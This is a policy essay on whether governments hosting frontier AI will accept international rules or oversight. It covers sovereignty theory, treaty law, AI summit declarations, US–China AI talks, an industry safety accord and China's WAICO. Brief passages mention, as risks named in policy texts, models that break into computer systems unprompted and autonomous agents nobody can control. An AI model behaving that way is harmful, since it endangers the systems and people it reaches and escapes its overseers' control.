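# Will governments that host frontier AI accept international rules or oversight? Sovereignty objections and the record of other technologies

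## What would a government be accepting, and what is sovereignty?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies in very few countries build nearly all of them. The government of such a country is a host government, and the developers there must obey its law. Diplomats, researchers and some governments have proposed international rules for frontier AI, from statements of principle to inspections of data centres. Whether any of these takes effect depends largely on the host governments, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. This rule is Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the treaty that governs how states make treaties (official British text, UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980).

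AI's effects reach far beyond the countries that produce it. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports, using figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such data centres. A government in one of those countries can regulate how people there use a model, but it has no authority over how a company in California trains one, even if criminals later use that model against the country's banks.

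### The host governments

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. A model can qualify through citations or historical interest, so the list includes more than frontier models. The research group Epoch AI uses a narrower measure, an index of capabilities. It found that every model at the top of that index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

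On a strict reading, only one government hosts frontier AI, and a second comes close. Britain and France belong on the list because each has a leading developer, Google DeepMind in London and Mistral AI in Paris. South Korea produced more notable models than either in 2025 and may join them.

All four governments have the legal power to regulate these companies, but they use it differently. The US Congress could require a licence for frontier models but has not done so. The federal scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a legal bulletin, Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before its wider release, and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. Britain has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models with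 the developers' cooperation. DeepMind also has an American parent company, so the British government shares power over the firm with the US government. France has passed much of its power to the European Union, whose AI Act sets binding testing requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission enforces those requirements.

### From a shared statement to a power to forbid

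"International rules" can refer to commitments that differ greatly in how much they require of a host government. The least demanding is signing a shared statement. A government could also accept a duty to notify other governments of serious incidents, common technical standards for testing, or a binding rule that its own regulators apply. Inspection by foreigners would be more demanding, and an international body that could forbid a project would be the most demanding.

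*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers three measures for comparing such commitments. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the state. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or prohibits. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and human rights, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. "Hard law" is the usual name for arrangements that score high on all three measures, or at least on obligation and delegation. "Soft law" covers the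 large middle ground.

AI examples of the lighter steps already exist or are under discussion at the UN. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives the fullest sketch of the heavier ones. A company would first have to notify its government before a very large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and in time obtain approval, much as regulators now approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor these national regimes and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on chips would bar a state from importing the most advanced ones unless the agency had certified its regulation. The table applies the three measures to one example of each step. The ratings follow from the definitions given by Abbott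 and colleagues, who wrote long before anyone proposed such steps for AI.

| What the host accepts | AI example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared statement | The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024 | Low | Low | Low |
| A duty to notify incidents | The EU AI Act's duty on developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents | High | Moderate | High |
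| Common technical standards | The shared testing framework that Camelli and de Mooij propose | Low | High | Low |
| A binding rule that national regulators apply | A treaty that obliges each party to run Belfield's approval scheme | High | High | Low |
| Foreign or international inspection | Audits of data centres by Belfield's agency | High | High | Moderate |
| A body with power to forbid a project | Belfield's chip agreement, the nearest proposal | High | High | High |

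The last example fits imperfectly because Belfield's agency could cut off a country's chips, which is weaker than a power to forbid. The threat would matter most to states with few chips of their own. Belfield also concedes that the design would be much less appealing if better algorithms let developers reach the frontier with far less computing power.

The row on incidents breaks the pattern because it combines a light duty, reporting an accident, with heavy delegation. A treaty could impose that duty with hardly any delegation, but inside the EU the Commission enforces the Act and the EU's court makes the final decision on what it means. So the burden of a rule is separate from its legal hardness. Abbott and colleagues insist on this distinction, since a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty.

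Their measures also leave out how intrusive a rule is. They class the US–Soviet arms control treaties as low on delegation, although some of those treaties let each side's inspectors onto the other's military bases. Delegation means giving authority to a third party, and these inspectors worked for the other side. A host government that let a rival's experts into its data centres would also be delegating nothing by this definition, but most officials would consider that a significant concession.

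Hard law is not always the better choice. Binding, precise rules with an outside judge make a promise more credible, but states take longer to agree on them and find them harder to adjust when the facts change. Softer agreements suit subjects such as AI, where governments still disagree about the norms and guard their autonomy closely. These agreements can also be hardened later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general in its language. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules, and a procedure for handling non-compliance followed.

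### Four meanings of sovereignty

Governments that reject such commitments often cite sovereignty. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four meanings of the word.

- **Interdependence sovereignty** is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders: goods, people, money, ideas, diseases.
- **Domestic sovereignty** is the structure of authority inside a state, and how effectively that authority regulates behaviour.
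- **Vattelian sovereignty** is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. The name comes from Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist. Many writers call it Westphalian, after the peace of 1648, which according to Krasner had almost nothing to do with it.
- **International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states as an independent equal that can make agreements.

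A state can have one of these without another; Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together." Somalia in the late 1990s could barely regulate its own borders, yet no outside power ran its institutions. The countries of Eastern Europe during the Cold War had full diplomatic recognition while the Soviet Union shaped their domestic politics.

A shared statement on AI affects none of the four. A duty to notify incidents depends on domestic sovereignty, since the government must be able to make its companies report, and it gives foreigners information but no authority. Common standards also leave authority at home, although people abroad will have written some of the rules. A binding rule applied by national regulators may even strengthen domestic sovereignty, because a government that has promised to require approval for large training runs needs powers over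 its companies that it may not have had before. Inspection is the first of these arrangements to seriously affect Vattelian sovereignty, because it gives outsiders a right to enter a building and examine what is in it. A body that could forbid a project would limit Vattelian sovereignty the most. Belfield's chip agreement would also affect interdependence sovereignty, because the host would no longer decide alone which chips it imports.

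So the complaint that international law takes power from domestic lawmakers, which Hathaway (2008) attributes to scholars known as the "New Sovereigntists", is much stronger against some steps than others. A government that rejects every rule keeps all of its Vattelian sovereignty, but it gains no control over models that foreign companies train and that reach its citizens over the internet.

States have often compromised Vattelian sovereignty. Krasner argues in *Sovereignty* that rulers have usually honoured one another's legal recognition but have been much readier to breach the principle of non-interference. Some of those breaches were forced on weak states, and others were voluntary. Krasner divides the voluntary ones into conventions and contracts. In a convention, such as a human rights accord, a government opens its conduct to outside scrutiny whatever the other signatories do. In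 a contract, it accepts limits only as long as the others keep their side. A promise to report AI accidents could work as a convention, but a promise to hold back a training run would almost certainly have to be a contract, since a host that stopped alone would fall behind.

### Treaty-making as a use of sovereignty

International lawyers' standard reply to the claim that a state gives up sovereignty when it accepts a treaty comes from a dispute over a ship. On 21 March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamer chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal in northern Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had been neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and the canal authorities turned the ship away under German neutrality orders. It waited eleven days and then went round by the Danish straits. Britain, France,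 Italy and Japan sued Germany under Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles, which required it to keep the canal open, on equal terms, to the ships of all nations at peace with it.

Germany argued that a neutral's right to stop such cargoes was an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it could not sign this right away in advance and had not intended to. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, rejected this argument in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may exercise its sovereign rights, and that a court should read such restrictions narrowly where the wording is in doubt. But they held that a state does not surrender its sovereignty by agreeing to a restriction, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." In Krasner's terms, the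 state uses its international legal sovereignty to limit its Vattelian sovereignty, as the members of the European Union have done.

The reasoning answers the purely legal objection that a sovereign state cannot bind itself, but it doesn't explain why a state should want to. *Wimbledon* is also an awkward precedent for free consent, because the victors of the First World War had dictated the Treaty of Versailles to a defeated Germany. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a study of the case, says the court got around the tension between sovereignty and international rules. The law has since become stricter about consent. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force.

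### How states join, qualify and leave treaties

Consent usually comes in two stages. A government's representative signs the treaty, and the state later ratifies it, formally declaring itself bound. Between the two, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, bars a signatory from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The gap gives parliaments time to decide and can last indefinitely. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, though it treats many of the rules as binding custom.

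The US constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all 100 senators voted, an AI treaty would therefore need at least eleven Republicans even if every Democrat backed it. Presidents can make some binding agreements without the two-thirds vote, but a later president can usually drop them just as easily.

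A state may attach a reservation to a treaty, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular clauses for itself, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose. The other parties can rely on the same reservation against that state. If a host government exempted its military laboratories from an inspection clause, for example, the other parties could refuse that government's requests to inspect their own military laboratories. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment adopted by a majority binds only the parties that accept it.

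A state bound by a treaty may not cite its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It may leave on whatever terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one party can release the others sooner. The length of notice would matter a great deal for AI, because twelve months is longer than the average lag that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models. A host that wanted to keep its lead or close the gap would therefore bargain hard over the exit clause.

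## What has the United States refused and accepted?

The US government has joined no treaty that limits how American companies develop frontier AI. It came closest in September 2024, when the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The Senate has not approved the treaty, which excludes national security activities. The rest of the record consists of weaker commitments, including summit declarations, understandings with China, a set of principles from the G20 (a forum of large economies), and a page of promises by American companies. US officials have also refused many commitments, sometimes on the same day that they accepted others.

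### Four summit declarations

The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China and India all signed the declaration there, agreeing to work together on the risks of frontier models, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced a text.

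| Text | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

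None of these texts created a legal duty. The United States refused the Paris text because it objected to the text's direction. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

The declaration issued a year later in New Delhi contained much less for the United States to object to. Business Standard counts 88 countries and international organisations behind it, compared with 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley. The Bletchley signatories had warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. The New Delhi signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also proposed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and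 best practices, and took note of a charter on wider access to AI. Both are voluntary and non-binding. The later declaration had more supporters but less substance, so a US signature in 2026 is weaker evidence of willingness to accept international rules than the one in 2023.

### What US officials have rejected

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the refusal most broadly in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI a month earlier.

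Kratsios repeated the point in New Delhi, saying that AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He offered other governments American technology instead. Under the American AI Exports Program, a partner country can build on American products, keep its sensitive data inside its borders and have its own leading AI companies included in the package. A new fund at the World Bank would help pay for the technology, and Peace Corps volunteers would help install it. Kratsios called this "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant owning and using the best technology. That does not quite match any of the four meanings of sovereignty that Krasner separates. A country that accepted the offer would control its data but depend on American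 suppliers for much of the rest.

Kratsios did not reject common standards. At the same summit, he announced that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would help develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These standards may well spread abroad with American products, without any international body to write or enforce them.

The United States holds the presidency of the G20 in 2026, which gives it a large say over the forum's agenda. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the US government had hollowed out that agenda. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the government would press other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. This goes further than declining to join such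 a body, because it asks other governments not to create one.

Trump himself made the most prominent statement on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's official term for AI. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

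According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump told a Fox News correspondent after the summit that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The two remarks are compatible if "globalist" means regulation by an international body and "moderate" means regulation agreed between two presidents. In the previous section's terms, Trump rejects delegation but does not rule out some obligation.

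Trump's public remarks leave little room for limits on American AI or foreign oversight of it. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open American AI work to China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. A cap on training runs would conflict with the first position, and foreign inspection of data centres with the second, even with no international body involved.

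### What the United States has accepted

The administration accepted five international undertakings on AI in 2026. The table gives the form of each.

| Undertaking | In writing? | Legally binding? | Does anyone check it? | Who runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue with China | Yes, in both governments' texts | No | No | Senior economic officials on both sides |
| Channel with China for AI incidents | Yes, in both governments' texts | No | No | Both governments were still building it on 10 November |
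| Human involvement in major military decisions | No | No | No | Nobody |
| G20 ministers' Carolina Principles | Yes | No | No | Each member's own ministries |
| Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration | Yes | No, a political declaration | No checks reported | The US State Department leads the group |

#### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue in Beijing in May. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry announced it the following week and described its purpose as better governance of AI. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted that the first meeting would solve no major problems but might try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

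US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for twelve hours on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent said afterwards that they had "formalized" the dialogue and wanted an "incident line" for constant communication, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The next step would be protocols for specific threats, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments face these dangers from third parties or accidents, and neither would have to hold back its own developers to discuss them.

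The Chinese commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' existing economic and trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue therefore starts with experienced staff and access to the leaders. But the same officials also negotiate tariffs and export controls, so a trade dispute could easily stall the AI talks.

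Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, contains the Chinese list. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The passages on AI match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. In both, the dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

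The American and Chinese versions differ slightly. In the American version the two countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese version they "agree on the establishment" of it. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list has no such item and uses "AI" throughout. If the governments' accounts differ on whether they agreed to a name, they may also disagree later about what the September text committed them to.

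Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the September text creates no duty to report anything, so an official who learned that an American model had broken into a Chinese company's network would not have to use the channel.

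*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that in a speech on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the governments were establishing, and said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be the most substantial part of the dialogue if it happened, because tests reveal which dangers a government fears and how well it can detect them. It is also hard to reconcile with Trump's wish not to open American AI work to China. Bessent had said in September that the dialogue would reconvene in Shenzhen two months later, but the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting there on 19 November does not mention a session.

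#### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent announced the November understanding in a television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, and described it in two ways. In the first version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, neither country should begin a "major military operation" unless a human takes part in the decision (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first version covers every military decision in which AI has a part, down to the choice of a single target, while the second covers only the launch of large operations, which no government is known to leave to a machine.

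No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump did tell reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That wording is broader than Bessent's and does not mention the military. Xi was also making a proposal, whereas Bessent described something both presidents had settled.

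The two governments did better earlier, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That text was narrower and just as unenforceable, but both governments included the affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting, so each could quote the other.

Even a written version of Bessent's formula would not settle what counts as human involvement, because a human can be "involved" by approving whatever a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

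Bessent said the administration could accept the understanding because it had "nothing to do with competition", while in the race for better models the United States "must stay ahead". The same explanation fits the dialogue and the channel, since all three leave American companies free to train and release what they like.

#### The G20 principles and Pax Silica

The G20's innovation ministers endorsed a US draft called the Carolina Principles at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September. Under these principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, work closely with companies to vet new technologies, and consider what is lost when useful products are delayed. The principles are non-binding, and every member backed them, including China and Russia, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch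 rules on AI, emerging tech*.

Here the United States accepted an international text whose main message about institutions is that governments should not build them. All the members agreed to a line stating what the White House official had aimed for at the start of the month. US officials can quote that line whenever someone proposes a new agency, but it does not require the European Union to dismantle anything, and it would not stop a later G20 presidency from proposing the opposite.

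The unanimity may not mean much. In the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits in its models to assert control over the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, supported innovation but warned of new threats from AI and wanted close international coordination. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, also raised the need for international standards and oversight, as InfoCom reported in *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). G20 leaders are due to consider the principles for formal adoption on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and has already announced a different agenda.

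Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, has a narrower membership. On 15 November ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that the signatories agreed to cooperate on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and on strengthening trusted supply chains. Of the four host governments, only the United States and Britain signed. The declaration aims to keep the inputs to AI secure and away from rivals, and it has no reported limit on what a member's own companies may train. Still, it shows that the administration will work through a standing international group when the purpose is to protect an American lead.

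### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which has no legal force. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

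The accord sets out four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unprompted. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

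This design is sensible on paper, and more precise than anything the United States has agreed with another government. Its weakness is in the third layer. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The signatories promise to meet regularly to develop standards, which may narrow the differences between them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain what the committee would do.

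The administration and its allies in industry give several reasons for leaving AI safety to companies. One is that, in the accord's words, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Huang argued in Chapel Hill that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, because the technology is still taking shape. Trump cited the race to build superintelligence, saying at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that he expected no prize for second place. Bessent adds that American companies at the frontier are the country's best defence against attacks that use Chinese models.

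Huang's argument is reasonable for products whose failures are small and easy to reverse, but weak for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, where the first actual harm could be very large. The argument from the race is strong against a rule that binds only American companies, but much weaker against one that also binds Chinese companies, as an international agreement would. As for responsibility, the signatories already conceded that a developer's own checks are not enough when they promised outside auditors.

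The administration is also willing to use government control when it sees a danger. In June it temporarily halted two of Anthropic's models on security grounds, InfoCom reports, and briefly used export controls to block foreign access to the company's technology. The government therefore has a good deal of domestic sovereignty over its developers, but it prefers to use that power case by case rather than under a general rule that would also limit its own discretion.

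The accord could still matter for international rules. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress did so, the United States would have mandatory audits and presumably an agency to supervise them. A treaty that required each party to audit its own developers would then add little to existing American law. Without such a law, the US government could not promise another country that American companies would keep to the accord, because it could not legally compel them.

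### Divisions inside the administration

The Treasury and the Commerce Department are quarrelling openly over chips. The Commerce Department runs export controls, but Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the administration's relations with China. In November he publicly criticised the department for leaving Megaspeed International off a trade blacklist. The company has ties to a businesswoman whom the US government is investigating for possible chip smuggling. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. Asked about disagreement in the cabinet, Bessent said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

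Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both pursue talks with China alongside export controls. Bessent designed the dialogue and the incident channel, and his department also wrote the tighter chip rule. Lutnick told interviewers in September that he had talked with Chinese officials about working together, and that he saw no reason to ease the export restrictions. The two men disagree mainly about how strictly to enforce the controls and who should be in charge of them, not about whether to cooperate with China or confront it.

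Bessent and Trump seem further apart on the dangers of AI. Bessent has criticised AI companies that put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent while lobbying for protection from lawsuits, and he wants national strategy to shift from more capable models towards stronger defences. Trump has dismissed the growing warnings about AI's risks and stressed the lead over China, according to the same Qazinform report. Kratsios presents regulation mostly as an obstacle to adoption. A foreign government asking what the United States would accept could get a different answer from each of the three men.

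The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cites the view of Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, that Chinese officials believe divisions in Washington drove the latest chip restrictions. They appear to have concluded that they should therefore protect Xi's relationship with Trump himself. Xi broke with decades of protocol to greet Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, two days after the new chip rule. Trump told him there that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the understanding on military decisions is not in any document that his successor could be asked to honour.

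## Do China, Britain and the European Union accept more?

China, Britain and the European Union all speak more warmly of global AI governance than the Trump administration does. A government can back a UN dialogue or found a new organisation without letting any outsider examine a model, so it is better to judge each one by what it has agreed to let others check. The EU's members have agreed to the most by a wide margin, because the European Commission can examine a frontier model and order it off the European market. Britain relies on voluntary tests and wants other countries to accept independent checks. China has founded an international organisation for AI, which seems to have no inspectors.

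### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's position dates from October 2023, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, China supported testing AI systems based on their level of risk, and UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. But the ministry also asked countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products and services. An institution with real powers would limit that sovereignty, and China has since said much more about sovereignty than about giving an institution such powers.

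Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A month later it had 38 members, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. China is the only government hosting frontier AI on the membership list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European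 standards project in China.

Joining the organisation requires very little. In a 2026 analysis of the agreement, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes only one concrete duty, an annual contribution on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. He mentions no duty to regulate developers or report accidents, and no power to inspect data centres. The organisation may work only on civilian AI. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap in access and deal jointly with risks. Its functions include matching AI suppliers with customers, training people, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

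WAICO's members take decisions in a Council, which can meet only if two thirds of them attend. The Council must first try for consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting needs 26, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted. Magliveras reports no Chinese veto, so the other members could in theory outvote China. That would be a serious concession by China if the Council could give its members orders. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, but the functions he lists are to coordinate, promote and share, which give it little basis for issuing orders.

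The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the agreement's effective date. But it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and names no third state that has ratified, so WAICO may not legally exist yet. Members can leave with a year's notice.

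Outside experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Central European think tank, Veronika Blablová describes it as mostly a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, expects it to normalize state control of information. Before the signing, Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China would use it to build agreement ahead of UN debates. All three could be right. China would gain from partners that vote with it and use its models, and neither requires inspectors.

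The Chinese government's account is closest to Blablová's. After China ratified the WAICO agreement, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Kazakhstan signed the agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, which also suggests that WAICO membership commits a country to little.

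### Digital sovereignty and the fear of losing control

In the week after the signing, China submitted a position paper on "digital sovereignty" to a UN meeting on the security of information technology. The foreign ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents the principle as the next step after "cyber sovereignty", China's older claim that each state may govern the internet within its borders. Under the new principle, countries may "independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development", as The Next Web quotes it. The Henan Provincial Government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) reports that the paper also opposes "small-circle governance" and rules that one country imposes on others.

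In October a ministry spokesperson added that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI on its own, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*. This claim goes beyond Vattelian sovereignty, the exclusion of outside authority. A country that lacks advanced chips cannot develop much AI, so the claim is also an argument against American export controls. European politicians use the phrase "digital sovereignty" differently. The Next Web notes that they mostly mean control over their own infrastructure and data, and less freedom from interference by other governments.

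The Chinese doctrine does not rule out a treaty with inspections. If China helped to write the treaty and ratified it, the inspections would not be imposed on it, and by the judges' reasoning in the *Wimbledon* case, its consent would be a use of sovereignty. But in practice the doctrine gives Chinese officials a ready reason to refuse. A foreign inspector who declared a Chinese training run unsafe would be judging a path that China claims the right to choose. Foreign testers might also document how Chinese models handle forbidden political subjects, which the government would be unlikely to welcome.

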